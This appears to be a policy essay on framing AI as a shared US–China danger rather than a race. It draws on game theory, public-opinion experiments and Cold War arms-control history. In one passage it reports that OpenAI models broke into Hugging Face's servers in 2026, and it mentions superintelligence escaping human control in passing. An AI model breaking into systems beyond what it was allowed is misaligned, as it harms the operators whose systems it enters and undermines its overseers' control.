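A president who privately sees AI as a shared danger still has to publicly defend a policy of restraint. In *Narrative and the Making of US National Security*, Krebs argues that leaders cannot pursue a policy for long unless they can justify it to the public. Political scientists call this public justification legitimation, and Krebs has also written about it with Stacie Goddard. When President George W. Bush sent more troops to Iraq in 2007, his administration described the violence there as "sectarian strife", while many Democrats called it a "civil war". Both sides believed that Americans would not want to fight in someone else's civil war, so the choice of words affected whether Bush could defend the policy.

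Krebs also describes how critics can strengthen the story behind a policy they oppose. Many Democrats attacked the Iraq War as a distraction from the real War on Terror. Their criticism reinforced the idea that the country was in a war on terror, which Bush had used to justify the invasion.

Supporters of AI regulation also appeal to American leadership. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes Democrats arguing that well-designed safeguards would help the country lead. That may be good politics, but it means judging safeguards by whether they help America lead, and one that slowed American companies would fail that test.

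Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. When politicians treat AI leadership as a matter of national survival, leniency becomes "the only patriotic option". Google, for example, asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models so that the country could have a single framework focused on national security. Anthropic, which is known for its warnings about AI, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

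The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and Abiri disputes all of them:

- **A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.** On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.
- **Safety rules slow developers down significantly.** Abiri replies that good rules can encourage innovation, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation.
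- **Getting ahead brings more security than haste costs.** Abiri expects rivals to obtain the same dangerous capabilities soon afterwards, often by copying them.

Abiri's reply to the first assumption is weaker than it looks, because American companies have kept renewing a lead of several months since 2023. The reply to the third assumption is stronger, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans whichever country is ahead.

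Abiri sees a milder version of the same trade-off in China. In 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, although they kept security assessments and strict content rules. Abiri thinks Beijing wanted to support the industry, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial because the government's deliberations are secret.

A president who already wants safety tests could use a shared-risk frame to answer the charge of helping China. The frame would have more influence in an official strategy than in a speech. *Best Practices in Grand Strategy Design* (2025) notes that democratic leaders who openly contradict a public strategy face questions at home and abroad, and that such documents influence how the state spends its resources. But these strategies constrain leaders only loosely. Trump's AI Action Plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing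 power, and less than five months later he allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

### How the rival reads their intentions

Jervis uses the story of the stag hunt to explain how suspicion spreads. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. They would all rather share the stag. If one hunter says that another might leave, the rest begin to worry that the speaker is about to leave too, and each has more reason to go after a rabbit. The suspicion can ruin the hunt even if everyone originally meant to stay.

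Governments also find it hard to judge each other's intentions from what they build. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies. Similarly, when a Chinese official reads that America seeks "dominance" in AI, the word could mean selling the most software or having an unbeatable army. A cautious official will prepare for the military threat.

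The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan's opening line also said it weakened advocates of safety rules in China. Presumably, their opponents could reply that China could not risk such rules while America was racing. A document written mainly for Americans could therefore change which policies people could defend in China. But this is one unnamed person's remark, which Samm Sacks passed on to Transformer. Chinese regulators have since published a new safety framework, so the plan did not end support for safeguards there.

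Yi-Ling Lu and others warn that race talk could also draw China into a real race. Werner (2024) raises a worse possibility in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the winner will take everything and that they can't catch up, they may try to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting chip production or even attacking Taiwan. Werner accepts that raising the alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed to the race and Washington were lagging, but did not think this was the case in 2024.

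A friendlier description will not necessarily reassure a rival. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-14*, a discussion of a book by Goddard, the political scientist David Edelstein objected that rhetorical appeals are ambiguous and that people fight over what they mean. For example, Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 described a danger to everyone, but he also wanted to widen America's lead, and Chinese state media treated the essay as an attack on China. The Cold War offers more evidence about when rivals believe such words.

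### Do frames follow interests?

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by power and interests, object that governments do what their situation requires and then find words to justify it. Krebs lists several versions of this argument, including the claim that a dominant story just reflects the interests of powerful groups. Duck of Minerva's *Does Grand Strategy Matter* (2015) considers the related possibility that American grand strategy was a self-serving justification for policies the country had arrived at by trial and error after the war. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI industry's lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain.

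American chip policy gives the realists some support. Biden and Trump both described a race with China, but Biden tried to keep advanced chips from China, while Trump agreed to allow some sales in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The race frame they shared cannot explain that difference, and at most explains what the policies had in common, such as the assumption that America must stay ahead.

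Krebs replies that power alone does not decide which story people accept. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush persuaded most Americans that they were in a war on terror. Six years later he held the same office but could not make them accept his description of the violence in Iraq. Krebs argues that the attacks had left people unsure how to understand the world, so a president with a good story could settle that question, but by 2007 they were no longer looking for a new story.

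Krebs also finds that failure in war tends to keep the dominant story in place, because the opposition blames the president for fighting badly and doesn't question the reasons for fighting. If AI works the same way, which Krebs does not claim, Chinese successes will lead Americans to argue about how to race rather than whether to. That is roughly what happened after Kimi K3, when David Sacks blamed regulation and Scott Bessent blamed Chinese theft. A president who could plausibly say that America was winning might find it easier to drop the race frame.

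It is hard to tell whether a frame caused a policy or merely accompanied it. Suppose a president starts describing AI as a shared danger and signs a safety agreement with China a month later. The new description may have made the agreement possible, or the president may have decided to sign and then looked for a way to explain it. A frightening accident could also have caused both. The evidence that the frame influenced the policy would be stronger if the description changed first, while the technology and the main interests stayed much the same, and if private records showed officials worrying about how to justify the agreement.

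Even then, realists could be partly right. An agreement may serve a country's interests and still fail because its supporters have no acceptable way to defend it.

### A worked example

A simple example shows when beliefs about a shared danger would change a government's best choice. Two governments must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The scores are illustrative, and higher is better.

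| What the governments do | No risk of disaster | With a risk of disaster | Same risk, larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −3 for the other | 4 for the racer, −3 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −2.6 each | −2.6 each |

Without a risk of disaster, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the government gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help in a single round, because each government would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

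Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that would take 20 points from each side. The probability is 15 per cent if one side races and 18 per cent if both do, so each side's expected loss is 3 points if one races and 3.6 if both do. A lone racer now expects 2 points and the other side −3, while two racers expect −2.6 each.

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), but racing is still the best reply to racing (−2.6 against −3). The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival will restrain with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and that of racing is 2*p* − 2.6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 2/7, so restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 29 per cent likely to restrain.

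Talk could matter most by changing how likely each government thinks the other is to hold back. If American officials keep saying that China will never hold back, they may push Washington's estimate below 29 per cent, and Beijing may conclude that Washington is about to race. A credible promise could raise both estimates, but each side would still need some way to check what the other was doing.

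Both governments also have to believe the danger is real. A government that dismisses it still goes by the first column of scores, so it races. Its rival, knowing this, races too, even though it takes the danger seriously, because racing gives it −2.6 and not racing gives it −3. Partial belief may not be enough either. With these numbers, a government that thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the danger is real will race whatever its rival does.

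The choice also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the example, it adds only 3 percentage points of risk, so a government that expects its rival to race gains little safety by holding back. If two racers produced a risk of more than 20 per cent, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival raced. A warning that each extra racer makes disaster much more likely is therefore a better argument for restraint than a warning that someone will cause a disaster anyway.

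Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. Many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's gain need not be the other's loss, and both gain from preventing dangerous mistakes. This argument is persuasive for trade and accidents, but less so for superintelligence, if the winner could use it to control everyone else.

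The example leaves out much, including disagreements within each government and the chance to respond to what the rival did last time. Jervis notes that if the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, so some cooperation might be possible even without a shared danger.

### When warnings strengthen the race

If the lone racer's prize rises from 5 to 7, its expected score rises from 2 to 4. That is more than the 3 it gets if both restrain, so racing is again the better choice whatever the other side does, even though the danger has not changed. Many warnings about AI raise both the danger and the prize. A warning that superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone also describes something more powerful than any army, and an official may focus mainly on that power.

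Someone can take the danger seriously and still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his 2024 essay, because he expected a large American lead to leave time for safety work. In terms of the example, he thought a lone leader could make a disaster much less likely. If a lead cut the risk to 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth 4, even with the original prize of 5. That is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a government that expected its rival to hold back would race.

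Aschenbrenner's critics can agree with him about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about whether winning the race would make it safer. Abiri doubts that the leader could keep control of what it built, because others would steal or copy it. Meta, for example, lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023 when someone leaked the weights online.

The problem with Amodei's "entente" strategy, from the same year, is that its threat of a superior military makes coming second look worse. If that threat lowered the score of the side that restrains alone by 2 points in the example, the rival would have to be at least 71 per cent likely to restrain, instead of 29 per cent, for restraint to be the better choice. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits should have the opposite effect, but it is conditional on China becoming a democracy, which the Communist Party would probably regard as a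 defeat.

Amodei had made a similar argument to Congress in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but said that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. Fear of an adversary can outweigh fear of even a very large danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who drew a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind.

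People who agree that AI endangers both countries can also disagree about how fast to develop it. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period will come before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that haste is already making companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and the collection's editors ask whether competitors under the pressure of a race would be open with each other.

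Warnings are more likely to encourage restraint when they describe a danger that a country cannot escape by winning the AI race. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 are a better example than a future superintelligence, because the accident happened in the country that was ahead and gave nobody a reason to think that repeating it first would bring global dominance.

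## Do shared-risk messages change public opinion?

In the most direct test so far, warnings that an AI race endangers everyone changed few Americans' minds, and warnings about falling behind China did no better. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI should stay under human control, even if that means developing it more slowly. They are much less sure about cooperating with China, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

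### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed different messages about AI to 2,000 American adults and published the results the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling company YouGov matched the participants to the adult population by gender, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe also registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

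Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on autonomous weapons, surveillance and other systems. One group of about 500 people read nothing else. A second group also read a nationalist message, which called for much more American investment and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third read that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read the same warning, but with a "common humanity" ending in place of Musk's remark. This ending quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought people could also create it "for the good of the world".

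Participants then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table uses the weighted answers from GovAI's *Appendix B* and leaves out people who were neutral or did not know.

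| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| No extra message | 49% agree, 14% disagree | 49% agree, 16% disagree |
| Nationalist | 48% agree, 17% disagree | 46% agree, 19% disagree |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% agree, 20% disagree | 50% agree, 16% disagree |
| Common humanity | 50% agree, 13% disagree | 51% agree, 15% disagree |

Only the message about the risks of an arms race had a statistically clear effect, and only on views about military investment. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement by 27 per cent, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. That figure describes a fall in the average score from about 0.61 to 0.45, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

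Even this effect is uncertain. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, pairing each of three messages with each of two statements. If no message had any effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time. The common humanity message also repeated the warning about uncontrolled military AI word for word, yet it did not reduce support for investment. If the effect is real, it may have come from Musk's mention of a world war. Alternatively, the warning may have caused it, and Hawking's more hopeful words may have cancelled it out in the common humanity group.

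The experiment also had every participant read about an arms race first, so it measured only the effect of adding a paragraph to that framing. It did not test what would happen if officials and journalists stopped talking about a race.

People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many Americans evidently saw no conflict between building military AI and cooperating with China to limit its dangers. A campaign could therefore persuade people to support cooperation without turning them against an arms build-up. People who had read about the risks of an arms race were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners need to explain the trade-off as well as the danger, and suggested testing opinion articles or videos.

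No close replication seems to have appeared, although Americans have heard far more about AI since 2018. One researcher has run two informal pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most decided they would trust nobody. In the other, participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after a Chinese AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but with so few people, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Participants in both pilots also already strongly preferred a joint international project to a race, which left little room for their support to grow.

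### What Americans say they want

How much Americans care about winning the AI race depends on what else the question mentions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000, asked how important it was for the country to lead. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked people to rate several goals separately. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a question that made people choose between options, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported another that Politico had asked 2,064 adults.

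| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is each of these goals for the government? | Human control: about 80% extremely or very. Competing with China: just under half |
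| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |

RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win, while Pew's figures look lukewarm. Much of the difference comes from how each report grouped the answers. In Pew's survey, 77 per cent of Americans said leadership was at least somewhat important, close to RAND's 72 per cent. Neither question mentioned what people might have to give up for the country to lead. Pew Research Center (2026) also asked people whether America or China was ahead just before asking how important it was to lead, so China was probably on their minds.

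When pollsters do mention a tradeoff, respondents usually favor caution. Swartz's (2026) *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the rules might give China the lead. A year earlier, most voters had told the same company that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people supported competing goals when they didn't have to choose between them.

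The Politico result was closer, and it shows that fear of AI does not settle what people think about the race. Taegan Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. That 63 per cent included 26 per cent who saw only a "moderate" risk. Fewer Trump voters than Harris voters favoured a pause (44 per cent against 58).

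Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 per cent thought the United States was. Tests of the two countries' best models suggest that the United States is ahead. If a president would face less backlash for no longer describing AI as a race when Americans think they are winning, these beliefs make that change harder.

### How wording changes the answer

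The clearest case is a partisan poll from May 2024, *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project. At first, 19 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, and 66 per cent wanted limits. The pollsters then told respondents that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked whether that was a greater danger than rapid development at home. They also asked how much respondents trusted the party to comply with an international agreement. When they repeated the opening question, support for the fastest development had risen to 33 per cent, and support for limits had fallen to 50 per cent.

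The same people answered twice, instead of being randomly assigned to separate groups, and some may have changed their answer because they could see where the questions were leading. They heard only one side of the argument, and an effect measured a minute later may fade within days. In its published advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project wrote that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

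Sponsors with other interests also get results that suit them. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from a technology industry group, found that 69 per cent of voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include musicians and writers worried about AI's use of their work, found guardrails to be more popular than leading China in technology. Both findings can be right, because a person may worry about China and still want guardrails more.

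A better approach is to ask about the same policy in several ways. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways and found support of between 59 and 78 per cent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The highest figure came from a question that offered only mandatory standards or no regulation at all, which favours standards. The range suggests that majority support for oversight is solid, but that no single percentage should be relied on heavily.

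### Warnings about China

Messages about China have moved opinion more than messages about AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports a September 2023 experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Some of them read a summary of American intelligence warnings about China's military, its theft of information and its subsidies, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts. The summary increased support in both parties for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China, whichever administration people thought had written it.

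People who read the summary did not see China as significantly more threatening than people who had not read it. The warning seems to have reminded them of a danger they already believed in and linked it to particular policies, which fits Entman's definition of framing. This may be why the messenger made so little difference. By 2023 the two parties largely agreed about China, so Democrats could believe the report without trusting Trump.

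Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist message had no such effect. Their comparison group had already read about an arms race, which may have hidden some of the message's effect. The 2023 experiment also had participants write down their thoughts about the summary, and it did not ask about AI. Despite these differences, the results suggest that the shared-risk frame is harder to promote than the race frame, because people promoting the race frame can appeal to strong views Americans already hold about China. Researchers have yet to test whether leaders could make the public less hawkish by playing the threat down.

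### Do hawks make peace more acceptable?

The closest evidence on that question comes from a 2017 experiment with 1,200 Americans (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Participants read about a fictional president in 2027, described as a hawk in some versions and a dove in others. The president either withdrew troops from the Arctic as a friendly gesture to China or left them there.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) concludes that hawks are better placed at home than doves to improve relations with an enemy, which is consistent with the saying that only Nixon could go to China. A conciliatory gesture toward China was unpopular whoever made it, but it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and only 12 for a hawk. If China responded in kind, the hawk became more popular and the dove still lost support. People were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest,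 and they saw a hawk who sought peace as a moderate.

If this applies to AI, a president known for promising to win the race would lose less public support over a safety agreement with Beijing than a known supporter of cooperation like Bernie Sanders would. But withdrawing troops is an obvious concession, and voters might not object to a joint safety test even if a dove agreed to it.

Hawks may have more trouble convincing the other side that they are sincere. In two experiments in 2021, Americans read about a Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic. They generally thought he was more sincere if he had a reputation for diplomacy. When the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, they were also more willing to reciprocate if he had that reputation. Closing more bases did not reduce the hawk's disadvantage. If Chinese officials react the same way, Beijing may have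 the least trust in hawkish American presidents, who can most easily defend an agreement at home.

American opinion since 2024 gives an imperfect real-world test. Views of China have warmed, and *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans surveyed in July favoured friendly cooperation over limiting China's power. Trump had met Xi two months earlier, but Democrats' views had warmed more than Republicans', which is not what we would expect if people were following Trump. Among Republicans who support his MAGA movement, 63 per cent still wanted to limit China's power.

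Technology is also an exception to the warmer mood. In a poll reported in WKNO's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026), 62 per cent opposed a large cut in trade with China, but seven in ten wanted to stop American companies from selling it sensitive high-tech products. Avoiding war may appeal to more people than other reasons to cooperate. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), supporters of both parties want to avoid fighting China, though they disagree about whether to cooperate with it or keep an advantage over it.

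### Wanting safety without wanting cooperation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features at random makes it possible to estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

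Across the seven countries, safety had a 12-point advantage over innovation. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Chinese participants also leaned toward safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to agree on them. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

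The experiment did not measure support for an agreement between America and China, and Americans may have imagined rules written with allies. Even that idea has limited appeal. When the AI Policy Institute compared support for 15 AI policies by party, coordinating standards with allies had the least support in both parties, with 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans in favour.

Many Americans therefore accept the danger that the shared-risk frame describes without being drawn to the cooperation it proposes. Distrust may be part of the reason. In the Gingrich360 poll, 74 per cent had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Warnings about AI do nothing to reduce that distrust, and someone who expects China to cheat can fully believe them and still oppose an agreement. Evidence that inspectors could catch cheating might persuade such a person more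 than another warning, though none of these surveys tested this.

### Why governments can ignore the public

Lundgren and Tallberg found that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and private companies, was the least consistent with what people, including Americans, wanted. China's approach came closer, since Chinese participants also preferred government control. In the full sample, well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others. They are a rough stand-in for policymakers, most of whom never answer such surveys.

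American leaders may lose little by ignoring these preferences. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A candidate who calls for caution may therefore gain few votes and face opposition from super PACs such as Leading the Future. Leaders may also think they understand the danger from China better than voters do. For any of these reasons, persuading a few hundred officials could matter more than moving national polls by several points.

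### The limits of surveys in China

There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese people too, but no published experiment seems to have compared race and shared-risk messages in China. Such a study could be run in both countries, as Schweinberger (2022) did with experiments on economic cooperation. The results supported the idea that people in a declining power are more critical of cooperation than people in a rising one, because they worry about unequal gains. If the same is true of AI, Americans who believe China has pulled ahead may be the hardest to persuade.

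Lundgren and Tallberg recruited participants through a commercial survey company and set quotas for age, gender and education, but people who join survey panels may differ from others in ways the quotas don't cover. Some Chinese participants may also have avoided answers that sounded critical of the government, which could partly explain a preference for national over international rules. The conjoint design reduces this problem a little because participants choose between whole proposals and never have to say outright that they distrust official policy. Even an accurate survey would be a poor guide to what the Chinese government will do, since its leaders do not have to win competitive elections.

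## Did calling nuclear war a shared danger change American–Soviet relations?

Twice during the Cold War, an American president described nuclear war as a danger both superpowers had to prevent together, and agreements with Moscow followed. This language probably helped in 1963, when both governments already had other reasons to want a treaty. In 1984 it changed little until a new Soviet leader, who would back similar language with concessions, came to power the next year.

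### From the missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Ten months later they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

| Date | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Test ban talks begin in Geneva | Both sides stop testing until Moscow resumes in September 1961 |
| October 1962 | | Cuban missile crisis |
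| Spring 1963 | Secret messages between the leaders | They agree to hold talks in Moscow |
| 10 June 1963 | President John F. Kennedy's speech at American University | |
| 20 June 1963 | | Hotline agreement |
| 2 July 1963 | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly accepts a limited test ban | |
| 5 August 1963 | | Limited Test Ban Treaty |

Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement Address*, said that the two strongest countries would be the main targets in any total war and that everything they had built would be destroyed within 24 hours. He described a "vicious and dangerous cycle" in which suspicion bred suspicion and new weapons led to counter-weapons, an idea close to the security dilemma. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere.

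Kennedy presented the rivalry as a real conflict rather than a misunderstanding. He called communism repugnant and blamed most of the world's tension on the communists' drive to impose their system on other countries. He expected Moscow to keep only those treaty obligations that served its interests, and argued that halting the arms race would serve them.

Kennedy's speech cannot have caused the Moscow talks or the idea of a hotline, because it mentioned both. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records, credit the secret messages and then the speech with easing tensions. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Until late that spring he had flatly rejected a treaty that left out underground tests, so the speech may have helped change his mind.

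The limited treaty also avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a full ban, because tests in the atmosphere could be detected without inspectors. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

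Both governments also worried about other countries getting the bomb. Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China most, and told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow might join in action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints, though Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Soviet officials worried more about West Germany. Shared danger and each side's suspicion of third countries therefore both contributed to the treaty.

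Records show that officials weighed the shared danger in private. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that the Soviets might cheat on a test ban treaty but told colleagues that the United States ran a greater risk without one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued in April 1963 that America needed an energetic test programme "in all environments" to stay superior. Kennedy won their approval for the treaty by accepting their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

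### The hotline

During the missile crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to send, translate and deliver. The hotline agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. The first link was a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

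Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step" to reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. American negotiators wanted to keep it mainly for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, according to the negotiating history published by FAS. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they explained their intentions to each other as their fleets operated nearby in the Mediterranean.

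Two countries can set up a hotline without giving up weapons or accepting inspections, but a hotline can't make their leaders tell the truth. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the American–Soviet hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied with an explanation that Carter considered false.

### Arms building after 1963

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its signatories also declared a common wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", as FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* records. By that measure it worked well, because the two superpowers stopped spreading fallout, which a later American government study tentatively linked to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. But China and France refused to sign and went on testing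 in the atmosphere for years.

But the treaty did not slow the arms race much. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. After the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out about twice as many tests as before. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 in 1980. The American stockpile shrank after the late 1960s, but engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile, so the number that could reach Soviet targets rose. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum cites, thinks the treaty did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests were expensive.

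In the 1970s the two governments pursued détente, a relaxation of tension, and signed many more agreements. In 1971 they promised to tell each other about any accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation that might start a war. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships, capped some long-range missiles and limited missile defences. In the preamble to the missile-defence treaty, they stated that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind".

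The two governments never agreed on what détente required beyond avoiding nuclear war. Soviet leaders thought they could avoid nuclear war with the United States while helping revolutionary movements in countries such as Angola and Ethiopia. Many Americans thought the Soviets were taking advantage of American restraint. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a new missile treaty, SALT II, and by 1980 détente was over. The next American–Soviet summit was in November 1985, after a six-year gap (Gorbachev Foundation, *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva*, 2020).

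Some of the agreements survived. Shared-risk language lasted best in agreements that protected both sides from accidents without changing which was stronger. Neither country resumed nuclear testing in the atmosphere, and both mostly kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, though the treaty never came into force. They modernised the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The 1984 upgrade added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. The two governments signed it in July, as recorded in the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984), when their talks on nuclear missiles had broken down.

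### Reagan before Able Archer

The second turn is often described as a change of heart by President Ronald Reagan, though his earlier speeches don't entirely fit that account. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, had a fright that November and started talking about peace in January 1984.

| Date | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1982 | Reagan calls nuclear war unwinnable | American arms build-up continues |
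| 8 March 1983 | "Evil empire" speech | |
| 2 June 1983 | Soviet leader Yuri Andropov calls accidental war a "common foe" | |
| November 1983 | | Able Archer exercise; new American missiles reach Europe; Moscow leaves the missile talks |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan's conciliatory address | |
| 8 January 1985 | | Both sides agree to new arms talks |
| 21 November 1985 | Joint statement in Geneva | Both sides agree to speed up the talks |
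| February 1987 | | Gorbachev drops a condition for a missile treaty |
| 8 December 1987 | | INF Treaty |

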